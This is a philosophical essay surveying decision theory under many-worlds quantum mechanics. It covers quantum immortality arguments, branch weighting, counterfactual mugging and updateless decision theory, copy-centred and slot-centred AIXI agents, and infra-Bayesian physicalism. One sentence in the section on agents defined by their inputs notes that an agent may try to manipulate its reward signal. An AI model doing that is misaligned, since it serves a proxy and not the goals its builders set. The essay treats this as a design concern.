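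Tegmark doubts this extension. In comments that Mallah quotes, he writes that if the argument were flawless he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet", which he isn't. He suspects that the flaw lies in treating death as abrupt, when brain cells fail one by one and self-awareness fades gradually. Mallah replies that how the other successors fade makes no difference, because what happens in their branches can't add to the weight of the branches where the person is fully conscious, and that weight shrinks with age in any case.

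Mallah turns Tegmark's remark into a general argument. If people lived forever at undiminished measure, almost all their experience would come after a normal lifespan, so the probability of finding oneself within a normal lifespan would be effectively zero. Since we do find ourselves there, he concludes that we aren't immortal. He grants that immortals would also be young once, and that any who reasoned this way then would be wrong. The argument therefore assumes that we should treat our present moment as a typical one, and a defender of immortality could reject that assumption.

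### What survival would be evidence for

Suppose the program goes through ten rounds, each of which deletes it in half its remaining weight. Its chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024 if collapse is real, but some successor is certain to survive if many worlds is true. Tegmark concludes that this successor could reject collapse with about 99.9 per cent confidence but could never convince anyone else. In nearly all the weight, other observers see the program deleted. The few who see it survive were just as unlikely to see that under many worlds as under collapse, so it gives them no reason to favour either.

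Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, defends the Everettian account of probability against David Lewis, who had argued that survival would be excellent evidence for many worlds. As O'Brien reports Papineau's reply, many worlds guarantees that there will be *a* survivor but not that it will be *me*. I learn that I am the survivor, which was no more likely under many worlds than under collapse.

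O'Brien argues that rejecting the evidence in this way creates two problems. The first concerns fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life would be impossible if the constants of physics were slightly different. Many physicists explain it by supposing that there are many universes with different constants and that observers can find themselves only in habitable ones. The philosopher Roger White objected that other universes don't make it more likely that *this* one is habitable. Papineau's reasoning has the same form, so anyone who accepts it should apparently reject the many-universe explanation too. Yet Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all shown some sympathy for such explanations.

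The second cost concerns identity. After an ordinary spin measurement, "I am the one who saw up" is informative, because the speaker could have been the one who saw down. After Wager, there is only one person the speaker could be. If a person is just a pattern of psychological continuity, "I am the survivor" means only that the survivor is the survivor. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that to make it informative, Papineau needs some further fact about who was who before the split, of the kind that Everettians like Carroll reject.

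Mallah's treatment seems to avoid both problems. Suppose 200 of 10 billion programs go through one round with equal weights. If collapse is real, about 100 survive, and under many worlds half of the 200 programs' measure remains. Either way, an observer has about a 100 in 10 billion chance of being one of the survivors, so being one favours neither theory. This reasoning compares shares of a population and needs no hidden fact about identity. It also doesn't undermine the fine-tuning argument, because a single universe with random constants would probably contain no observers. Mallah allows one exception, which is that if the program were the only observer that had ever existed, its long survival would support many worlds. Even then, it should refuse another round, because that would halve its measure again.

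### Must a rational agent count empty branches?

O'Brien's remaining challenge is about choice. The Deutsch–Wallace theorem proves how to weight a given list of possible payoffs. Someone who leaves deletion off that list when judging their own future experience does so before the proof begins. According to O'Brien, Wallace admits in his 2012 book that he has no knock-down argument against such a person. Everettians who want to call the person irrational must add an axiom that empty branches count, or adopt an account of identity on which each person already belongs to one branch. If they do neither, O'Brien thinks there is no fact about who is right.

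He is right that the theorem doesn't settle this, but the program doesn't have to draw up its list from nothing. Its old utility function already assigned a value to being deleted. If the program values each branch as it used to value the corresponding outcome, that value carries over and Wager is worth 2. To get 6, the program has to decide that the old value applied only to being deleted in every branch. Its past choices are consistent with this, but it then has to accept the preference for deleting a successor with 5.9, which very few agents would recognise as something they had wanted all along.

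O'Brien suggests that human psychology might favour the other answer. In his story, a future civilisation discovers that its power stations should have destroyed the world many times in the past twenty years. Scientists conclude that the stations do destroy it constantly, and that people remember only the branches that escaped. Some people are terrified at first, but nobody can stay terrified for decades in a world that seems safe and prosperous. Most end up ignoring the empty branches, and O'Brien takes this as a sign of what people really care about.

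The story gives only the survivors' reactions. Their calm shows that people get used to a danger that has never visibly harmed them, as people living near a volcano do even in a single world. It is weak evidence of what the same people would have chosen before the first power station opened, when they could still decide how much of their future would have anyone in it.

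## What each successor wants after the split

The survivors in O'Brien's story care about less than they might have before the first power station opened. A milder change of this kind seems to follow every split. Before the spin measurement, Alice values Bet at 4. Afterwards, one successor is pleased to have 6 and the other is sorry to have 0. Each uses "my money" to mean the money in her own branch.

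### New information or a new goal?

On the uncertainty reading, this is ordinary learning. The 2/3 was Alice's confidence that she would see up. Once she looks, her confidence rises to 1 or falls to 0, and her goal of being rich stays the same.

On the caring reading, the weights 2/3 and 1/3 were part of what Alice wanted. The successor who sees up now seems to care about the up branch to degree 1 and the down branch not at all. She has learned which branch she is in, but Alice already knew that both branches would exist, so it isn't obvious why this should change what anyone wants.

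A defender could say that the same rule, "care about whoever will continue me", applies before and after the split. Greaves describes the caring measure as belonging to the present person-stage. Both successors continue Alice, but neither continues the other. Similarly, somebody who always supports the local football team will support a different team after moving to another town. Whether their goal has changed depends on whether it was to support the local team, whichever that is, or one particular team.

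Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* includes an agent like this among three designs for a selfish agent. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. In everyday life, this narrowing would not show in the agent's behavior. If the up successor still cared about both branches, in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3, she would make the same choices as a successor who cared only about herself, because nothing she does can affect the down branch.

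### Diachronic consistency

Diachronic consistency, one of the axioms behind the Deutsch–Wallace theorem, applies when Alice's successors could carry on in either of two ways after a split. If every successor finds one way at least as good as the other, and at least one finds it better, then Alice must also prefer it when she considers the whole sequence before the split.

An agent that averages by weight satisfies it automatically. Let successor i have weight wᵢ, and let her choose an option that splits her again, with payoffs uᵢⱼ in branches that have shares pᵢⱼ of her own weight. She values the option at

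Vᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼuᵢⱼ

Each final branch has weight wᵢpᵢⱼ from Alice's point of view, so she values the whole plan at

V = ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢpᵢⱼuᵢⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ

If a successor does better by her own standards, her Vᵢ rises and so does V. The holder of the earlier voucher, for example, values the draw at 6 × 1/25, or 0.24, and prefers to cash the voucher for 1. Alice multiplies both figures by the holder's weight of 1/5 and gets 0.2 for the cash and 0.048 for the draw, so she also prefers the cash.

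Alice's plan to be a physicist in one branch and a musician in the other can fail the test, because the musician would rather be a physicist. Wallace imagines that the musician has forgotten how the decision was made, and expects her to reverse it. Both successors are then physicists, and Alice loses the variety she wanted.

A musician who remembers the plan and still values both branches as Alice did would keep playing, because she values the mixture at 11.5, including the bonus for variety, and physics in both branches at only 10. So the plan fails only if her goal narrows at the split to cover just her own branch. Wallace's formal framework requires this, because it makes a successor's preferences depend only on the state of her own branch.

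### Why agree with one's successors?

Wallace's main defence of the axiom is that planning requires successors who will carry out the agent's decisions. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, he allows for exceptions. Someone who asks a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine treats their later self as an opponent. Wallace observes that we don't usually regard such conflicts as rational, and that they arise between selves who otherwise mostly agree. The drinker trusts the friend to keep her word later and expects to be grateful in the morning.

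Wallace also allows that if copying people were rare, it would be callous but not irrational to make a copy of yourself, send it to do a dangerous job and take steps to stop it from shirking. But Everettian branching happens at least trillions of times a second, by his rough count, so an agent could not treat its successors this way in general and still act.

This is a good reason for an agent to agree with its successors about most things, but it doesn't rule out a single plan for variety. Alice could protect such a plan by signing a contract that fines the musician for changing careers.

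Mandolesi, in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, finds a second assumption inside the axiom that has little to do with time. Mandolesi calls it Branch Independence. It says that when two plans differ only in some branches, the agent must choose between them by looking at those branches alone. Consider three bets on electrons with equal weights for up and down:

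- A pays $1,000 if the result is up and costs $100 if it is down.
- B pays $1,000 if the result is up and nothing if it is down.
- C is B, followed by A for the successor who sees down.

Suppose the agent prefers A to doing nothing. Diachronic consistency then requires it to prefer C to B. This is easy to accept if we average by weight, since B is worth $500 and C is worth $725. But an agent that has not yet accepted weights may think that C's extra $1,000 branches add nothing to the ones B already provides, so nothing makes up for the loss of $100.

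Wallace's argument about action does not work against this agent, because the agent need not be in conflict with its successors. The successor who sees down after B could refuse A for the same reason the agent did, which is that rich successors already exist. The agent and its successors have the same preferences because the goal has not narrowed. Branch Independence therefore needs a separate defence, and someone still undecided about weights probably does not have to accept it.

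### Counterfactual mugging with a quantum coin

Averaging by weight kept Alice and her successors in agreement because each successor's choice affected only her own term in the sum. A comment on Wei Dai's essay describes a case where one successor's choice also affects the other. You are about to be copied, and one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If you are selfish, you now want that copy to choose the 2 units for the other, but when the time comes it will choose the 1 unit for itself.

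Wallace notes that in an Everettian universe a copy's actions can't causally affect the original. But a predictor can make one branch depend on what the agent would do in another, without any signal passing between them. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, introduced a case of this kind. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tells you it tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and asks you for $100. On heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You didn't know about the arrangement until now. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950, but now paying just costs you $100.

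An electron with equal weights for up and down can replace the coin, with amounts of 10 and 1. The predictor studies Alice before the split. In the up branch, it pays 10 if it has worked out that she would hand over 1 in the down branch.

| Policy | Up (weight 1/2) | Down (weight 1/2) | Value before the split | Value to the successor who has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | −1 |
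| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, paying is worth 5q − 0.5 before the split and refusing is worth 5(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.55.

Strictly speaking, Alice does not violate Wallace's axiom if she wants her successor to pay, because the axiom applies only when no successor objects. Here the up successor prefers the policy of paying, but the down successor prefers to refuse. Alice's plan therefore depends on the down successor, who would rather not carry it out, and this is the sort of conflict the axiom was meant to exclude.

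In a single-outcome model, nobody receives the 10 if the result is down, so it is merely counterfactual. In the many-worlds model, someone with all of Alice's memories still receives it.

### The case for paying

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes what was later called updateless decision theory, supports paying. Its agent is a program that receives its memories and sensory data as input and chooses an output. For each possible output, the agent considers what would happen in every world it cares about, including those its observations seem to exclude. In the quantum case, its response to seeing "down" also determines what the predictor does in the up branch, so it compares 4.5 for paying with 0 for refusing, and pays.

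Such an agent can usually ignore the worlds where it did not receive the input, because they don't depend on its response. It therefore behaves like any other successor after the spin bet, although its goal has not narrowed. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes two universes of equal weight. The decision affects both, and learning that you are in the one where you must pay gives you no reason to decide differently.

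Supporters of paying also appeal to stability. If Alice could foresee the offer, she would want to bind herself to pay, perhaps by agreeing to forfeit a larger sum to a third party if she refused. One commenter on Nesov's post, who worked on decision systems that can modify themselves, argued that any system that would refuse will change itself into one that pays. It is simpler to design a system that does what it would have committed to doing.

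Other readers imagined a second predictor, No-mega, which gives 10 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. One of them calculated that, with the amounts used here, committing to pay is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. This is a fair reason not to commit in advance to paying every such predictor, but it doesn't remove the conflict between Alice and her successor when both know which predictor they face.

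### The case for refusing

The down successor can reply that she will lose 1 and get nothing for it. Alice had a reason to care about the up successor, who would continue her, but the down successor lacks that reason because the up successor doesn't continue her. For this reason, Wei Dai's narrowing agents refuse to give up the 1.

Followers of causal and evidential decision theory, which judge an act by what it causes or by what it is evidence for, also refuse. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an online reference entry, calls both theories dynamically inconsistent in this case, because a follower of either would have agreed beforehand to pay. The successor can admit this. The inconsistency shows that Alice should have bound her to pay, and would have given up anything less than 4.5 in both branches to do so. But Alice didn't, and it is too late for the successor to gain from having been bound.

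One argument for paying rests on the successor's own interests. The predictor may find out what she would do by simulating her, so she can't tell whether she is the real person in the down branch or a simulation in the up branch. If she is the simulation, handing over an imaginary 1 earns the real Alice in the up branch 10. The argument works only if the simulation cares more about that Alice than about its own brief existence. It also requires a simulation detailed enough to have experiences, and another commenter thought a predictor could work out the decision without one.

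### Should the model make a difference?

With ordinary bets, an Everettian who follows the Born rule makes the same choices as someone who believes in collapse. The same is true here for the two kinds of agent just described. The updateless agent pays whether or not the other branch is real, and the agent whose goal has narrowed refuses in both cases.

The model does matter to a successor with some generosity. Under collapse, generosity gives her no reason to pay, because there is nobody to receive the 10. In the many-worlds model, the other successor receives it. Since the branches have equal weight, she should pay if she cares about the other successor more than a tenth as much as about herself. Nesov excluded this motive by stipulating that the coin gives the same result in nearly all branches by weight.

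A reader of Wei Dai's essay suggested that an agent would pay if it valued the money of all its copies across the multiverse. Another reader replied with a version in which Omega uses the quadrillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. That digit is the same in every branch, so no copy receives the prize, but an agent that didn't yet know the digit would still have done well to commit to paying. The updateless argument for paying therefore works even if no copy benefits, whereas concern for one's copies is a reason to pay only if some copy does. That concern still gives some agents a reason to pay that they did not have in the old model.

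### Which earlier goal?

If the successor should pay because an earlier goal still binds her, we need to know which earlier goal. Wei Dai notes that an agent whose values are narrowing would, if it could modify itself, freeze the values it has at that moment. Alice would freeze her concern for both branches if she could modify herself before the measurement, while the down successor, able to do so a second later, would freeze her concern for herself.

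A person might instead regard the narrowing as a mistake and undo it, but Alice has been splitting all her life, so she would have to choose how far back to go. If the down successor returns to the goals she had a minute ago, she cares about the up successor again and pays. If she goes back a year, she also cares about all the Alices who have separated from her since then. Wei Dai observes that someone who goes back to before their first observation is no longer selfish at all. The offer draws attention to this measurement, but nothing in the physics makes it the right place to stop. The goal "that I am rich" has no date attached, and it didn't need one in the old model, because last year's Alice and today's wanted the same person to be rich.

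## Agents defined by their inputs, their location or their computation

Someone who programs an agent has to write a formula for what "I" refers to, a question Alice never has to settle. In the proposals below, "I" refers to whatever receives a certain stream of inputs, whatever occupies a certain place (or descends from that occupant by copying), or a certain program wherever it runs.

### Inputs

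De Blanc mentioned that an agent can avoid ontological crises altogether if its utility depends only on its percepts, the inputs it receives from its sensors. A new theory of physics changes what the agent believes about the causes of its percepts, but the percepts it could receive stay the same, so its utilities need no translation.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined, works like this. At each step it takes an action a, receives an observation o and reads a reward r(o) from it. Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-slot Framework*, writes the value of an action after a history h as

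V(h, a) = Σₒ μ(o | h, a) [r(o) + γV(h, a, o)]

Here μ is a model of the environment that gives each observation a probability, V(h, a, o) is the value of continuing from there, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. AIXI isn't given the true μ, so it averages over every environment that a computer program could generate, giving simpler ones more weight.

De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Some goals also can't be expressed in terms of inputs. The doctor who will die before her patient's treatment begins will never receive any input about how it went.

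Branching is a problem even for goals that really are about inputs. Suppose the agent signs Bet and receives its payoff as a reward. In the old model, it will receive one stream of percepts, either "up" and then 6 or "down" and then 0. In the many-worlds model, one successor receives the first stream and another receives the second. The agent still has a utility for each stream, but the goal "maximise the reward I receive" was defined for a single stream and includes no rule for combining two.

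AIXI can't represent two observations that both occur, because every environment it considers assigns probabilities to the next observation, and these sum to one. The many-worlds model doesn't have this form until somebody enters the branch weights as probabilities. AIXI then values Bet at 4 and accepts it. It reaches the Born rule's answer only because of this limitation, much as de Blanc's transition tables did when we filled them with weights.

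In *Algorithmic Idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller describes a patient who has paid a company to run a simulation of him later. The patient knows exactly what will happen in the world, so his doctor can't understand what he is unsure about. Müller's approach starts with the question of what such a patient should expect to experience next. An agent whose goals concern its inputs needs either an answer to that question or a way to value several streams of inputs at once.

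### Slots and copies

Orseau's framework allows several streams. Agents occupy numbered slots, which we can think of as computers or robot bodies. At each step, every agent acts. The environment then copies some agents into other slots and deletes others, and each remaining agent receives an observation. An agent remembers its history but doesn't know its slot number. Orseau considers only environments in which the agents don't affect one another, so in this respect the copies are like successors in different branches.

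"My future rewards" has an obvious meaning for a single agent in a single place, but Orseau found no single obvious equivalent for agents that the environment can copy, and listed some candidates. The agent could count the rewards that arrive in slot 1, those in its present slot, those of all its copies, or only those of the copy that does worst. The mathematics also permits definitions that nobody would want, such as counting whatever arrives at step t in the slot whose number is the tth prime.

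One of the agents Orseau develops is copy-centred, which means that it cares about all its copies. Its value function, in slightly simplified notation, is

V(h, a) = Σᵢ Pᵢ(h) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(h, a) Σₒ μ(i→j, o | h, a) [r(o) + γV(h, a, o)]

Pᵢ(h) is the agent's confidence that it is in slot i. Pᵢⱼ(h, a) is the importance it gives to a copy in slot j, and μ(i→j, o | h, a) is the probability that the environment makes this copy and sends it observation o.

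The agent has to weight its copies because an unweighted total can be infinite. If the number of copies doubles at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, each step contributes 1.8 times as much as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. Orseau gave equal weight to all copies made from one agent at the same step, and called this choice arbitrary.

A slot-centred agent cares about a place. In its static form it has a fixed slot i and the value function

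V(h, a) = Σₒ μ(i→i, o | h, a) [r(o) + γV(h, a, o)]

which includes only futures in which it has always been in slot i and remains there. Orseau compares the slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to maximise while ignoring all other accounts. In its dynamic form, the agent cares about whichever slot it occupies now. This can set it against its own successor. Suppose it is in slot 1 and the environment is about to copy it into slots 1 and 2, where both copies will see the same thing. The copy in slot 1 won't know which slot it is in, so it will act for the benefit of both, although the earlier agent wanted only slot 1 to do well. The agent has to plan around this.

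### Offers of transfer and copying

Orseau tested these agents in a companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, in the same conference volume (*Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). In one experiment, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′ or move to the next slot for a reward of R. In the other, moving takes two steps. The environment puts a copy in the next slot and gives it R, while the original receives 0 and disappears one step later.

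| Agent | Accepts a direct move | Accepts copying followed by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | If R is greater than R′ | If R is greater than R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) |
| Slot-centred, static or dynamic | Never, if R′ is above 0 | Never, if R′ is above 0 |
| Ordinary AIXI, after a suitable history | If R is noticeably greater than R′ | If R is noticeably greater than R′ |

The copy-centred agent makes the two-step move only if R is much larger than R′. If γ is 0.9, staying put forever is worth R′/(1 − γ), or 10R′. If the agent accepts one copying and then stays put, the new copy gets R now and later rewards worth 9R′, while the original gets nothing. Each has half the importance, so the plan is worth (R + 9R′)/2, which exceeds 10R′ only if R is more than 11 times R′. If γ is 0.99, R must be more than 101 times R′.

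Yet the two procedures end in much the same way, with one agent in the next slot. The copy-centred agent has assigned half its future to an agent that exists for only one step, and deleting that agent doesn't return that half to the survivor. In this respect, the copy-centred agent resembles a program that refuses Wager because it sums over all the weight.

Ordinary AIXI makes the opposite choice. It learns only from its own history, and any surviving agent's history shows that it has always been the copy that received the reward. As Orseau puts it, AIXI never expects to be the one deleted. It therefore acts as though it averaged over survivors, which is the rule behind the quantum suicide argument, although it has no goal about survival. The copy-centred version of AIXI would make the same mistake if it considered all computable environments, because no observation reveals that there may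 be two copies. If it considers only copy-and-delete environments, it requires the 11-fold reward.

Some static slot-centred agents have to learn how the environment assigns slots. Orseau proves that if R and R′ are equal and such an agent is forced to follow a fixed rule for long enough, it will keep following the rule forever, whether the rule is to accept copying or to refuse it. The agent assumes that it has been in its favoured slot all along, so it treats following the rule as safe and any departure as something that might lose it the slot. Its goal is definite, but its inputs never show whether its actions have served that goal.

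### From slots to branches

The copy-centred value function applies easily to quantum branches because it expresses the caring reading as a formula. Like that reading, it leaves open whether Alice's two successors matter equally or according to their branch weights, since Pᵢⱼ could represent either.

The effect of Orseau's equal weights depends on when the copies are made. If the up result splits in two at the same step as the measurement, there are three copies, and the two winners together have 2/3 of the importance. If the winner splits one step later, the two resulting winners together have 1/2. In a network of computers, a programmer can define the steps and count the copies made at each one. Branches have no definite number and don't form in steps, so only the version with branch weights makes sense for them.

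The slot-centred goal of looking after "the place where I am now" applies differently to branching than to copying a program. When a computer copies a program to another machine, one copy is still on the old machine. After a spin measurement, both Alices are sitting in the same chair, each in her own branch, and neither branch is more the original than the other, so the goal applies equally to both.

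On the diverging picture, one could treat each whole world as a slot with an occupant from the start. Pᵢ(h) would then be Alice's confidence about which world is hers, as on the uncertainty reading. But in a deterministic environment, Orseau's definition divides this confidence equally among all slots whose occupants share her history, rather than in proportion to the Born weights of their worlds.

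Orseau also constructed an environment that branches without any weights. At each step it copies every agent, and one copy sees 0 while the other sees 1, whatever they did. After t steps there are 2ᵗ agents, one for each possible string of t zeros and ones. For every deterministic single-agent environment with these two observations, such as a game of chess encoded in binary, exactly one agent has a history that fits it.

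In Orseau's environment, some agent is certain to see a string of t zeros, which would have a probability of 2⁻ᵗ in a world that tosses fair coins. Every history occurs in this environment, so an agent in it can never gain evidence that it is somewhere else. Knowing where it is wouldn't help it choose, because every possible observation follows every action. Adlam and Barandes think the many-worlds account is in much the same position without the Born rule. An agent that identifies with its inputs or its copies has nothing to aim at in such a world unless something else supplies the weights.

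### Computations

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, now also called Formal Computational Realism, treats "I" as a program. Kosoy and Appel introduced it in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) summarises its central idea as the view that something exists if the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. For example, if somebody works out the 700th digit of pi, the universe then contains that digit. Similarly, the Alice who sees up exists if the universe contains what Alice's program does when its input is "up".

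Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the bridge transform to decide which computations the universe runs. It starts from a joint hypothesis about the outputs of programs and the physical state of the world. Roughly, we imagine changing a program's output while keeping the physical state the same. If the hypothesis still allows this combination, the output can't be inferred from the physical state, and the universe need not have run the program. If the hypothesis rules it out, the universe contains the result. For example, a screen that displays the 700th digit of pi would have to look different if the digit were different, but a rock would not.

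Where an infra-Bayesian agent has no basis for a single probability, as with its own future choices, it uses a set of probability distributions. It judges each plan by the worst expected loss under any distribution in the set. The loss depends on which histories of the agent's program the universe realises, so it is defined whether the agent has one successor or several.

### A quantum toy model

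In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Gergely Szucs applies this to a small model of an agent in a quantum environment. The agent consists of a memory tape and a policy that determines its action after each series of observations. It observes the environment, records the result and acts. The agent and environment together evolve without collapse.

The model assumes the Born rule for every measurable quantity of the combined system. It assumes nothing about how the results of different measurements are correlated, because quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for quantities that cannot be measured together. The bridge transform turns these assumptions into a set of beliefs about which of the agent's histories exist.

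The highest probability these beliefs allow that a given history exists is always 1, because one can always extend the physical model to include another copy of the agent. Szucs therefore studies the highest probability these beliefs allow that the history doesn't exist, and compares it with the probability that the history doesn't happen if collapse is real.

The two are not equal in general. Suppose an agent with two possible actions observes an electron once, with equal weights for up and down. If collapse is real, the agent has a probability of 1/2 of not seeing up. In Szucs's model, the probability that no copy sees up is at most 1/3. In the same example, it cannot be certain that at least one of the two copies is missing, so copies that have seen different results can coexist, as Everett held.

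The model still differs from Everett's. In a review posted with Szucs's paper, one of the framework's creators explains that only some branches contain a copy of the agent. Szucs also finds that a copy with a short history can be harder to exclude than all the longer histories that continue it, so branches could loosely be said to disappear.

Although exact agreement fails, Szucs proves upper and lower bounds (Theorem 4.19). For any set of complete histories, the highest probability that none of them exists is at most the probability that none of them happens under collapse, and at least another function of that probability. Both bounds approach 1 when the Born rule makes it very unlikely that any of the histories happens, and 0 when it makes this almost certain.

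This gives us an answer to Price, who could not see why a low weight should make us care less about a person who certainly exists. In the model, the agent isn't certain that such a person exists. Its beliefs allow that an unlikely successor is almost certainly absent, so when it relies on that successor for a good result, it has to plan for the successor's absence.

### One bet and many bets

The expected losses also differ. Suppose the agent's loss is 0 if it sees up and 1 if it sees down. If collapse is real, the expected loss is 1/2. In Szucs's model the loss is 1 only if no copy sees up, so the worst expected loss is at most 1/3. The framework requires that realising more computations never increases the loss. This makes the agent optimistic, in that a copy that does badly doesn't cancel the success of one that does well.

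We can extend this example to the stakes of the spin bet. If up and down had equal weights, Bet would be worth 3 to an agent that follows the Born rule, so it would sign Safe for 3.8. An agent in Szucs's model that measures its loss from the best payoff of 6 loses 6 only if no copy sees up. Its expected loss is at most 2, so Bet is worth at least 4 to it and it signs Bet. This agent is closer than the Born-rule agent to one that looks only at the best branch.

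Szucs notes that the probabilities of absence seem to match those of the collapse account as the number of available actions grows. If so, the importance of a bad result depends partly on how many actions the agent can choose from. This is awkward for a translation of ordinary goals, and de Blanc's method had a similar problem with useless buttons.

Szucs shows that the differences need not average out over many steps. If the environment stays in whatever state the first observation finds, that observation determines the loss at every later step. Theorem 4.26 therefore requires that the agent have some way of getting from any state to any other with a probability above zero. The proof also assumes that each observation fully determines the environment's state.

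Under these conditions, a policy's loss in the model is never greater than its loss under collapse. It can fall below the best loss achievable under collapse only by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. The best achievable loss per step is therefore the same in both cases in the long run, and a policy that is optimal in either case is nearly optimal in the other. If these conditions don't hold, the losses can differ, but the same policies are still optimal in the long run because only the first observation is irreversible in this model.

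An agent that makes thousands of small bets will thus behave much as the Born rule requires. This helps less with a goal such as "that the treatment works", which depends on a single, unrepeatable event. A finite quantum environment like the one in the model can always return close to an earlier state, so the theorem doesn't cover a world in which patients die or operators delete programs.

The model can also be used to choose a policy when decoherence has not produced separate branches. In a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend measures a particle inside an isolated laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend thinks her measurement caused a collapse, she may expect Wigner to get either of two results with equal probability. Without collapse, one of her policies makes his result certain. Szucs finds that when the loss depends on what Wigner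 sees, the friend in the model chooses the policy that is best without collapse, while a friend who believes in collapse chooses another.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) argues that a purely quantum system can't deliberate, because comparing actions requires copying a model of the world and quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown states. Even if the system were given ready-made copies, the linearity of quantum mechanics would prevent it from reliably carrying out the best action. Deliberation therefore needs the stable states that decoherence provides within branches. If this is right, treating the whole superposition as one agent doesn't avoid the question of which copy counts.

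### What the old goals still need

Because Szucs's model assumes the Born rule, it can't replace the Deutsch–Wallace argument as an explanation of why the weights should guide decisions. It does offer a way to get from the probabilities of separate measurements to beliefs about which successors exist, without an axiom such as branching indifference. According to the review, if there is decoherence, any statistical test that a copy of the agent can run will eventually confirm the collapse account's probabilities. That would help with Albert's worry about observed frequencies, although it relies on the Born rule, which he wanted explained.

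The agent also has to translate its old loss function into one about computations, which Szucs acknowledges can be a non-trivial problem. The goal "that I am rich" is relatively easy to translate, since the agent can assign a low loss to histories in which its inputs show a large bank balance. But this is again a goal about inputs, so a convincing forgery of a bank statement would satisfy it. For the garden that nobody will see, the agent would have to decide which computations a flourishing garden runs. The proposal to treat utility as a quantum operator also lacked a way to translate old goals.

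Another obstacle is the rule that more computation never makes things worse. If suffering is a computation, a doctor who wants her patient not to suffer wants the universe not to run that computation, and the original framework can't express this preference. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a version without the rule, but according to the review, the quantum results need to be rechecked for that version.
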